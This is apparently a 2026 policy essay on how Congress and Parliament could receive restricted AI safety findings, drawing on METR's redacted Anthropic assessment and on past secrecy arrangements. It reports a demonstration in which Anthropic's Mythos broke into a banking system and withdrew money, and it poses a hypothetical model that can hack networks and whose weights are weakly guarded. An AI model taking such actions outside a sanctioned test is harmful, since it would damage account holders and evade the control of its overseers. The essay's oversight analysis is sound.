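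Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from METR's assessment of the company. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that the information "could accelerate other AI developers". METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. But it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing the redacted information.

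The company's reason is plausible. A rival that learned which training techniques had worked could copy them at once, and faster progress everywhere might leave less time to make models safe. Here, unlike in the UK network test, the evidence for a finding may be what makes it dangerous. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in keeping the same information from competitors, and outsiders cannot tell which consideration mattered more.

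The redactions make the conclusion hard to check. Lorica writes that the acceleration could be anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and that it falls to 1.4 if the comparison includes other companies' models. A legislator might see little need for action at 1.1 and an emergency at 2.9. METR's confidence in a figure near the middle rests partly on evidence the legislator cannot see.

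METR and Anthropic also disagreed about whether Anthropic's July models had crossed the company's own early warning threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models were low. But after reading a private version of the risk report, METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. A legislator with only the public version would have to choose between the two judgments without seeing why they differed.

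On 27 November Liam Byrne, on behalf of the House of Commons committee he chairs, asked Anthropic for the unredacted METR safety report within a week, according to *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report* (Faisal, 2026). Anthropic refused on 4 December. White (2026), who heads the company's operations in the UK and Ireland, replied that the redacted evidence was too commercially sensitive to provide. She accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called this a trade-off that the company continued to assess.

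Byrne (2026) wrote back the same day, this time asking for the report in confidence by 11 December. He conceded there was a case for not publishing commercially sensitive material, but argued that Anthropic could still show it to a committee privately. He is right that Anthropic's stated reason is mainly a reason not to publish. To justify withholding the evidence from a committee as well, the company would need to argue that the committee might leak it, and White did not argue that in the letter.

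A president who restricts a covert action briefing is elected and must put the reasons in writing. In METR's case, a company decided what to withhold and explained its decision in one sentence.

A briefing for a very small group might suit this evidence better than it suits most AI findings, because a single careless disclosure could help a competitor. But METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure what to make of it. Specialists had studied the material for 11 weeks, so eight politicians without technical staff would probably get little from an hour with it and would have to rely on whoever presented it.

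### What legislators would do with the information

A covert action can go ahead without a vote in Congress, so the eight do not have to persuade their colleagues to support it. An AI finding may show that the law is inadequate, and the eight cannot change the law without their colleagues' votes.

In their August letter, the senators argued that reviewing frontier models ultimately requires a statute. By early December there were three serious bills, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to oversee the evaluation of advanced models, and would let the government block dangerous ones.

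| Bill | Sponsors | How it would test models |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Government evaluators work inside the companies |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff | Independent organisations do the tests, and each release needs approval |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Representative Lori Trahan | Independent organisations do the tests, with no binding federal safety standards |

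None of these sponsors is in the Gang of Eight. The SAFE AI Act would also let the government limit how fast a developer's models improve and require a minimum level of human oversight. METR's redacted evidence is relevant to whether such a limit is necessary and where to set it. If only the eight saw that evidence, the people writing the clause would have to work without it, and the eight could not explain in debate why they supported or opposed the clause.

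The four party leaders among the eight have unusual influence over legislation, and the majority's leaders largely control which bills reach a vote. A Speaker who had heard an alarming AI finding might schedule a bill that would otherwise have waited. Members also regularly vote on secret intelligence budgets that most of them have not studied, and rely on colleagues who have.

That kind of trust is harder to sustain for a new regulatory law. The companies affected will lobby against parts of it, and undecided members will want reasons to support it. If a leader says only that the secret evidence is frightening, colleagues may suspect exaggeration. Rivals within the eight could also give contradictory accounts of the same briefing, as members did after the briefings on warrantless surveillance and interrogation.

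Some AI findings do not call for a law. If a model discovers a flaw in the software that controls a power grid, the urgent task is to repair it. Legislators can add little in the first few days, so briefly limiting the briefing to a few of them would barely hinder Congress. The argument for that limit weakens once the flaw is fixed and the remaining question is whether grid operators should have to meet a higher standard.

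### Which committees can judge an AI finding

It makes sense to brief the leaders of the intelligence committees on covert action because they oversee the agencies that carry it out. They also understand foreign spying, and their committees have secure rooms and specialist staff with security clearances. They would be well placed to hear that a foreign intelligence service had tried to steal a model's weights.

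Other committees oversee most of the civilian agencies that deal with frontier models. The Senate Commerce Committee and the House Science Committee oversee the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Commerce Department agency where the government set up its AI testing centre. The homeland security committees oversee the agency that defends civilian networks. None of these committees has a reserved seat in the Gang of Eight.

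Legislators have already had to judge what AI companies show them. Andrew Garbarino, the Republican who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, attended a closed-door demonstration of Anthropic's Mythos. The model found a flaw in a banking system, withdrew money from accounts and then repaired the flaw, according to The News International's *'It's scary': US congressman reacts to Anthropic's powerful AI model* (2026). Garbarino called it "scary". Such a demonstration also concerns the committees responsible for banking, and a finding about pathogens would concern those responsible for public health.

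The committee that oversees an agency does not always oversee the people who make its decisions. In November the testing centre, by then called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, was still formally an independent division of the Commerce Department. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. A commerce committee that summoned the centre's director might therefore question someone who had not made the important decisions.

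The number of committees involved is a good reason to have a single group that hears everything, since each committee might otherwise know about one incident and miss a pattern across several companies. But the eight would be an odd choice because half specialise in intelligence and the other half lead their parties. They could spot a pattern only if someone brought them every relevant finding, including the unclassified ones.

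### Whether developers would cooperate less

Unlike the CIA, which cannot refuse to tell the president about its own covert action, a frontier AI developer can refuse to let outsiders test its models or read its records unless a law requires it. Companies may share less with the government if they expect whatever they share to reach hundreds of legislators.

METR's experience gives this argument some support. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR as saying that Anthropic gave it "unprecedented access" to internal data. Anthropic might have refused that access if it could not redact the report, and then even METR's main conclusions would have remained unknown. Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but thought them worth accepting if the report depended on them. Similarly, foreign intelligence services may withhold help with covert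 action if they expect Congress to leak.

Yet cooperation on the company's terms has not satisfied legislators who asked for more. On 10 August Greg Casar, a Democratic House member, led dozens of colleagues in asking OpenAI and Anthropic to release more about their recent security lapses. Both companies sent some information, but neither met the standard the members requested, according to his office's *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026). Casar has an interest in portraying the companies as evasive, since he wants to ban superintelligent AI. Still, the companies were free to choose which of his questions to answer.

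The government can compel disclosure instead. On 26 October the FTC demanded that Anthropic executives testify in a widening AI safety inquiry (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). The statute governing the FTC lets it give confidential business information to congressional committees if it notifies the company of the request. Committees can also issue their own subpoenas, and Mowshowitz has urged Congress to subpoena the full METR report and whatever else Anthropic knows.

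A subpoena can produce existing documents, but it cannot make a company look for problems it would rather not find. If every worrying test result had to go to Congress, a cautious lawyer might advise the developer to run fewer tests or write less down. A duty to report therefore works much better alongside a duty to test. All three December bills provide for testing, and the SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies, which would make it harder for staff to avoid tests that might reveal problems.

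Even if Congress could compel developers to disclose their findings, it would still benefit from their goodwill. Employees who want to help can explain a confusing chart or warn an evaluator that a benchmark is misleading, whereas hostile ones can answer every question literally and volunteer nothing. A developer is more likely to help if it believes that legislators will keep its training methods confidential. That belief depends on how carefully Congress handles the information, so a commerce committee with strict rules could offer more reassurance than eight leaders with none. Voluntary cooperation will remain a practical concern for most of 2027 whatever Congress passes, because most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months. Until then, Congress will depend on subpoenas and on what the companies are willing to share.

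## Other ways to share sensitive AI findings with legislators

Legislatures have tried to supervise secret activities in several ways besides briefing eight leaders. Congress once gave a single committee a legal right to know about all the government's nuclear work. Today, at most a dozen committee leaders hear about the most secret weapons programmes on Congress's behalf. The British Parliament relies on a committee whose members the prime minister nominates. These arrangements differ mainly in who decides which legislators hear a secret, who advises those legislators, when the restriction on access ends and what the public learns.

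### The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy

During the Second World War, officials hid the cost of the atomic bomb in several agencies' budgets, and four committee chairmen got the requests through Congress. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 replaced this informal group with a Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. The committee had nine members from each chamber, no more than five of them from the same party, and received every bill on atomic energy. The Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations* quotes two scholars who called the joint committee probably the most powerful in the history of Congress.

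Much of that power came from access to information. The Act required the new civilian Atomic Energy Commission to keep the committee "fully and currently informed", a phrase that Congress later reused for the intelligence committees. In 1954 Congress extended the duty to the Defense Department's atomic work and told every other agency to supply any information the committee requested on the subject. The committee had about 20 staff, at first twice what the law allowed most committees, and could borrow experts from the commission. The committee insisted on hearing about decisions before officials made them. From 1951, for example, the commission had to wait 30 days before sharing secret atomic data with another country, which gave Congress time to block the exchange.

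Officials still sometimes refused to share information with the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. Lewis Strauss, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission from 1953 to 1958, also advised President Eisenhower, and he withheld some information from the committee to keep that advice confidential. An official who both supervised AI testing and advised the president could give the same reason for withholding findings from legislators.

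The rest of Congress learned very little. Stuart Symington, a senior member of the Senate's armed services and foreign relations committees, had spent 18 years on Armed Services without learning how many nuclear weapons the country had. He also could not get the military to tell his subcommittee where it kept nuclear weapons overseas, so he joined the joint committee in 1971 to find out.

Symington was shocked by how closely the joint committee worked with the people it oversaw, especially Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the navy's nuclear submarine programme. Another member, Craig Hosmer, had complained in 1960 that the line between the committee's decisions and the commission's was "shadowy and blurred". Most members had wanted more nuclear power from the start. As public concern about reactor safety grew in the 1970s, the campaign group Common Cause called the committee a "huckster for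 the nuclear power industry". Congress abolished it in September 1977 (U.S. Congress, 1977). Under the U.S. Code, the committees responsible for nuclear energy had to be informed in its place.

Secrecy was one reason the committee grew too close to its subject. Another was that members could serve indefinitely without giving up another committee seat, so few left. When one committee holds all the information, colleagues who suspect it of bias have trouble proving it. A single AI committee would face a similar risk if it heard mostly from developers and its members mainly wanted American companies to stay ahead of China's.

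A joint committee on AI might also be much weaker than the atomic committee. In 2004 the 9/11 Commission suggested a joint intelligence committee modeled on the atomic committee, but Congress did not create one. "Nobody wants to serve on a joint committee," a senior Senate Republican aide said in Roll Call's *Panel That Folded in 1977 Is Suddenly Hot Again* (2004). The aide also doubted that the atomic committee had been very effective, which is hard to reconcile with the scholars' account. A better reason for doubt is that a new committee could not use the old one's main threat, the legislative veto, which the Supreme Court struck down in 1983. Other members of Congress also knew little about atomic energy and usually deferred to the atomic committee. An AI committee could not expect as much deference, since dozens of AI bills are before Congress.

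### Full committees with technical staff

Congress could instead require officials to report AI findings to every committee that oversees the relevant agencies. Because the law would specify the recipients, no president could limit them to political allies. Congress already divides intelligence oversight this way. Ten committees besides the two intelligence committees have some part in it, according to a 2019 report by the Congressional Research Service.

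That report also gives a reason to brief more people, since the few outsiders who know about a secret operation may overlook essential details and accept assumptions that a larger group would reject. It suggests that legislators ask what assumptions about the threat underlie an operation, what might go wrong and what would happen if nothing were done. Legislators could ask the same questions about an AI test, but they would need technical help to judge the answers.

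Cleared committee staff could provide that help, but they depend on the chair for their clearances. In 2018 the R Street Institute proposed letting each member of the House Intelligence Committee hire and dismiss one committee aide. The chair could reject the member's choice only for good cause. If some of those aides had technical training, a member who disagreed with the chair could get independent advice about an AI finding.

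If all committee members were briefed at once, nobody would have to lift a restriction on briefings. The public might still learn little, because telling more legislators a secret does not declassify it. The main drawback is that more people could leak it.

### Waived special access programmes

The Defense Department has its own kind of restricted briefing for special access programmes, which protect secrets with stricter limits than their classification level would normally require. The U.S. Code's *Special access programs* requires the defence secretary to report each programme's cost and progress to the defence committees every year. The defence committees are the armed services and appropriations committees of both chambers and the appropriations subcommittees on defence.

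The secretary may leave information out of a report if including it would harm national security. The programme is then called "waived", and the secretary must give the missing information and the reasons for the waiver to the chair and senior minority member of each defence committee, at most 12 people in total.

These leaders have some advantages over the Gang of Eight. They control the programme's budget and are entitled to its cost figures each year. A new programme also cannot start until 30 days after the defence committees receive notice of it, even under the waiver. However, the U.S. Congress lets the head of the agency that maintains the country's nuclear warheads waive the wait as well.

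The leaders can also get some help from staff, because the Department of Defense's *Management, Administration, and Oversight of DoD Special Access Programs* (2024) gives access to the committees' staff directors and one security manager for each committee. But a staff director runs the whole committee's staff and may know little about the technology. Only the defence secretary or the deputy secretary can approve access for anyone else.

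The law sets no end date for a waiver. Documents from special access programmes normally stay classified for at least 40 years, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *DoD Special Access Records to Stay Classified at Least 40 Years*. The public cannot even learn that a waived programme exists. Such secrecy may suit a new weapon that the government will use for decades, but many AI findings are out of date within months, and most concern products that a company intends to sell.

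### Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee

The British committee has nine members from both houses of Parliament. The prime minister nominates them after consulting the leader of the opposition, and the houses appoint them. The members elect their own chair, and in 2020 they chose Julian Lewis over the government's candidate. The Institute for Government's *The Intelligence and Security Committee* calls the committee's access to secrets "unparalleled" in Parliament but notes that it relies on the government to supply them. Ministers can refuse it sensitive information on national security grounds. In February 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether the government would let the committee summon witnesses and punish intelligence officers who misled it. Jarvis (2026) replied in *Intelligence and Security Committee* that the existing law was designed to give the committee the access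 it needed.

The prime minister also has considerable control over what the public reads. The committee cannot publish a report until the prime minister confirms that nothing in it would harm the agencies' work, or until the committee has removed anything that would. It marks each cut with three asterisks, which show readers where text is missing but not how much.

This process can be slow. The committee expected to publish a report on Russian interference in March 2019, but the report did not appear until after that December's general election. The Institute for Government thinks the government probably objected to the conclusions rather than to any risk to secrets. The committee finished a report on Iran in November 2023 and was still completing the checks in March 2025. A report on what a new AI model could do would be mostly out of date after such a delay.

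The Intelligence and Security Committee oversees parts of the Cabinet Office, a central government department, but the committee's own staff work for that department. In its *Annual Report 2023–2025* (2025), the committee complained of "continued interference" by the department and said these problems had at times left it unable to do its job. The Cabinet Office had cut the committee's allotted staff from 15 to nine since 2013, and its annual budget from £1.84 million to £1.425 million. Over the same period, one of the Cabinet Office units the committee oversees grew from just over 50 staff to 116. In *Cabinet Office*, Lewis (2026) told the House of Commons that the previous committee, which he chaired, had been particularly concerned about the department's dominance.

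In April 2026 Jarvis said the Cabinet Office had agreed to the increase in budget and resources that the committee wanted. The increase does not make the committee independent, however, if the department that provides the money can cut it again.

The committee's remit is also narrow. A 2013 agreement lists seven intelligence and security organisations for it to oversee. The AI Security Institute, part of the government's science department, is not among them. Liam Byrne's request for METR's unredacted report on Anthropic came from an ordinary Commons committee. Such committees lack the secure computers, storage and vetted staff that the intelligence committee uses for secret material.

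### An open summary and a restricted annex

A report for any of these audiences can be split into an open summary and an annex restricted to a few readers. The five senators who asked about the June restrictions on AI models suggested this format for the administration's reply. For an AI finding, the summary could describe what a model did and under what conditions, and the annex could explain how it did it.

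Legislators who read only the summary could still debate the finding, and voters would know that it existed. But whoever divides the material can hide a mistake in the annex or write a summary that understates the finding. Congress has often argued with the executive about what should stay secret. *Secrecy Versus Openness* (Relyea, 2004) describes disputes over investigations of the September 11 attacks and the Iraq war, and bills to create a body that would settle such disputes quickly and impartially.

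Britain tried another solution in 2026, after the House of Commons demanded documents about Peter Mandelson, a former ambassador to Washington. Under a compromise, the intelligence committee decides whether to withhold documents whose release the government thinks would damage national security or international relations. On 5 March the Intelligence and Security Committee (2026) reviewed a proposed cut to one document and told the government to make it. In November Little (2026), the Cabinet Office's most senior official, wrote that her staff would review another batch and refer any documents that might need cuts. This arrangement is better than letting the government decide alone, because the committee can read the passage and has less reason to protect officials from embarrassment.

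On the four questions, the arrangements compare as follows:

| Arrangement | Who decides the audience | Who advises the legislators | When the restriction ends | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gang of Eight | The president | Usually nobody | When the president chooses, with a review every 180 days | Usually nothing |
| Joint Committee on Atomic Energy | The law | About 20 committee staff | No set date | Some testimony from open hearings |
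| Full committees | The law and committee rules | Cleared committee staff | No restriction within the committees | Whatever the committees may publish |
| Waived special access programme | The defence secretary | Staff directors | No set date | Nothing |
| UK committee | The prime minister and Parliament | A small staff employed by the government | When the prime minister clears a report | A report with marked cuts |
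| Two-part report | Whoever controls the annex | Depends on the audience | When someone releases the annex | The summary |

### One AI finding under a copy of the Gang of Eight

Suppose Congress has given government inspectors access to frontier AI developers. On day 0, the inspectors report that one company's unreleased model can break into well-defended networks, and that 600 employees could copy its weights without setting off an alarm. By day 14, the company has cut that number to 60. It finishes the repair on day 100 and releases the model on day 120.

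If Congress copied the rules for covert action, the president could brief only the Gang of Eight on day 0, giving written reasons for telling nobody else. The eight would probably come without aides. They could object, or urge the president to pressure the company. The president would also have to tell the other intelligence committee members that a restricted AI finding existed and describe it in general terms, but there would be no deadline for doing so, and officials would publish nothing.

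By day 14 the eight might not know about the partial repair. The covert action law requires the president to report significant changes to an operation, but a clause copied from it might not cover a company's security work, which is not an operation. A member who asked would learn that 60 employees could still copy the weights, but would have no engineer to say whether 60 was too many. The commerce committees would know nothing, and could be finishing a bill that set no standard for protecting weights. The government would still have told the public nothing.

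On day 180, the president would have to open the AI finding to both intelligence committees or give the Gang of Eight new reasons for keeping it secret. By then, customers would have been using the model for 60 days. The president could still renew the restriction, perhaps by arguing that the details would help thieves at other companies. If the intelligence committees got access, they could hold closed hearings and propose a law. The commerce and homeland security committees would still have no right to the same information, and officials would not have to publish anything.

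### The same AI finding under a modified version

A modified version could keep the small first briefing but choose who attends based on the type of AI finding and change what happens next. In the table below, "leaders" means the chair and senior minority member of each committee.

| Type of AI finding | Who hears first | Who hears within 14 days | What officials publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model can help make a pathogen | Leaders of the intelligence, homeland security and health committees | All members of those committees, without the method | That a model failed a safety test, once its safeguards are stronger |
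| Thieves could copy a model's weights | Leaders of the intelligence and homeland security committees | Nobody else | An account of the weakness, after the repair |
| A company concealed a break-in by its model | All members of the committees that oversee the matter | The same members | The incident, without details that would help attackers |
| A model is unusually good at hacking | Leaders of the intelligence and homeland security committees | All members of the intelligence, homeland security, commerce and science committees, without the method | The result, without the method |

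Each leader could bring a cleared technical aide and a cleared lawyer. A restriction would lapse after 180 days unless most of the briefed leaders, including at least one from each party, voted to renew it. They could also end it early.

Officials and legislators would keep a joint log of every briefing, recording the date, who attended, which documents they saw and which questions officials promised to answer later. The Senate Intelligence Committee's security director already records what the committee shares with other senators, according to the Congressional Research Service. The Department of Defense's *Special Access Program Policy* (2024) assigns a central office to keep records of what Congress receives about special access programmes. A signed log might have prevented the disputes over the CIA's interrogation briefings.

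The inspectors' report in this case contains two AI findings, so its parts would go to different people:

| Day | Who knows | What they can do | What officials publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Eight committee leaders and 16 aides hear about the hacking and the weights | Question the inspectors, and get advice on whether the government can order a repair | Nothing |
| 14 | All members of the intelligence, homeland security, commerce and science committees learn about the hacking; the leaders hear about the partial repair | Hold closed hearings and draft rules for testing models | That an unnamed model can break into well-defended networks |
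| 180 | The restriction lapses, and the same committees can read about the weights | Hold open hearings and set a security standard for all developers | The company's name, the weakness in general terms and the date of the repair |

Eight legislators would still hear first, but the leaders of the homeland security committees would replace the four party leaders, who have less time and seldom specialise in computer security. The party leaders could receive the hacking result on day 14, since they help decide whether a bill reaches a vote.

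On day 180, the briefed leaders would have little reason to renew the restriction because the company finished its repair on day 100. Under the plain copy, they would not have had a vote on renewal. The method of breaking into networks could stay in a restricted annex for longer because other attackers might still use it.

A court might see the renewal rule as resembling a legislative veto if a vote by eight legislators changed what the executive had to disclose. Congress could probably avoid this by requiring officials to deliver the whole report to its secure offices on day 0, then using its own rules to decide which members could read it. A president might still resist, as President Obama did in 2009 when the House tried to take control of restricted briefings. But the president's claim to control the information would be weaker, because the AI finding concerns a private company's product,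 not an operation the president ordered.

### What the modified version would cost

More people would know about the weakness from the start. At the illustrative rate of 0.5% used earlier, the risk of at least one leak in a year rises from about 4% with eight people to 11% with 24. The four sets of committees that hear about the hacking on day 14 have perhaps 150 members between them, which would put the risk above 50%. Inspectors should therefore write that report as if it will leak, and leave out anything that would help an attacker.

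Even the public notice on day 14 carries some risk. Only a few companies could have built such a model, so a foreign intelligence service might guess which one and start recruiting its employees while 60 of them could still copy the weights. The leaders might reasonably delay the notice until the repair was complete, though people who run computer networks would then have less time to prepare before the model's release.

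Inspectors would have much more to do. They would have to write an open summary, a committee report and an annex, answer questions from 16 aides, check the repair and help keep the log. Briefing Congress would leave them less time for the next inspection, though a single joint session for all eight leaders would save some time.

People would also argue about how to sort AI findings. A company would often prefer the smallest audience, and could describe almost any embarrassing discovery as a security weakness. Committees that were told late would claim the matter belonged to them. Some AI findings would be hard to divide, for instance if the model had used the same weakness that exposed its weights to break into a network. The inspectors could make the first decision and record their reasons in the log. The briefed leaders could then vote to widen the audience, but not to narrow it, so a company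 would gain nothing by lobbying them for more secrecy.
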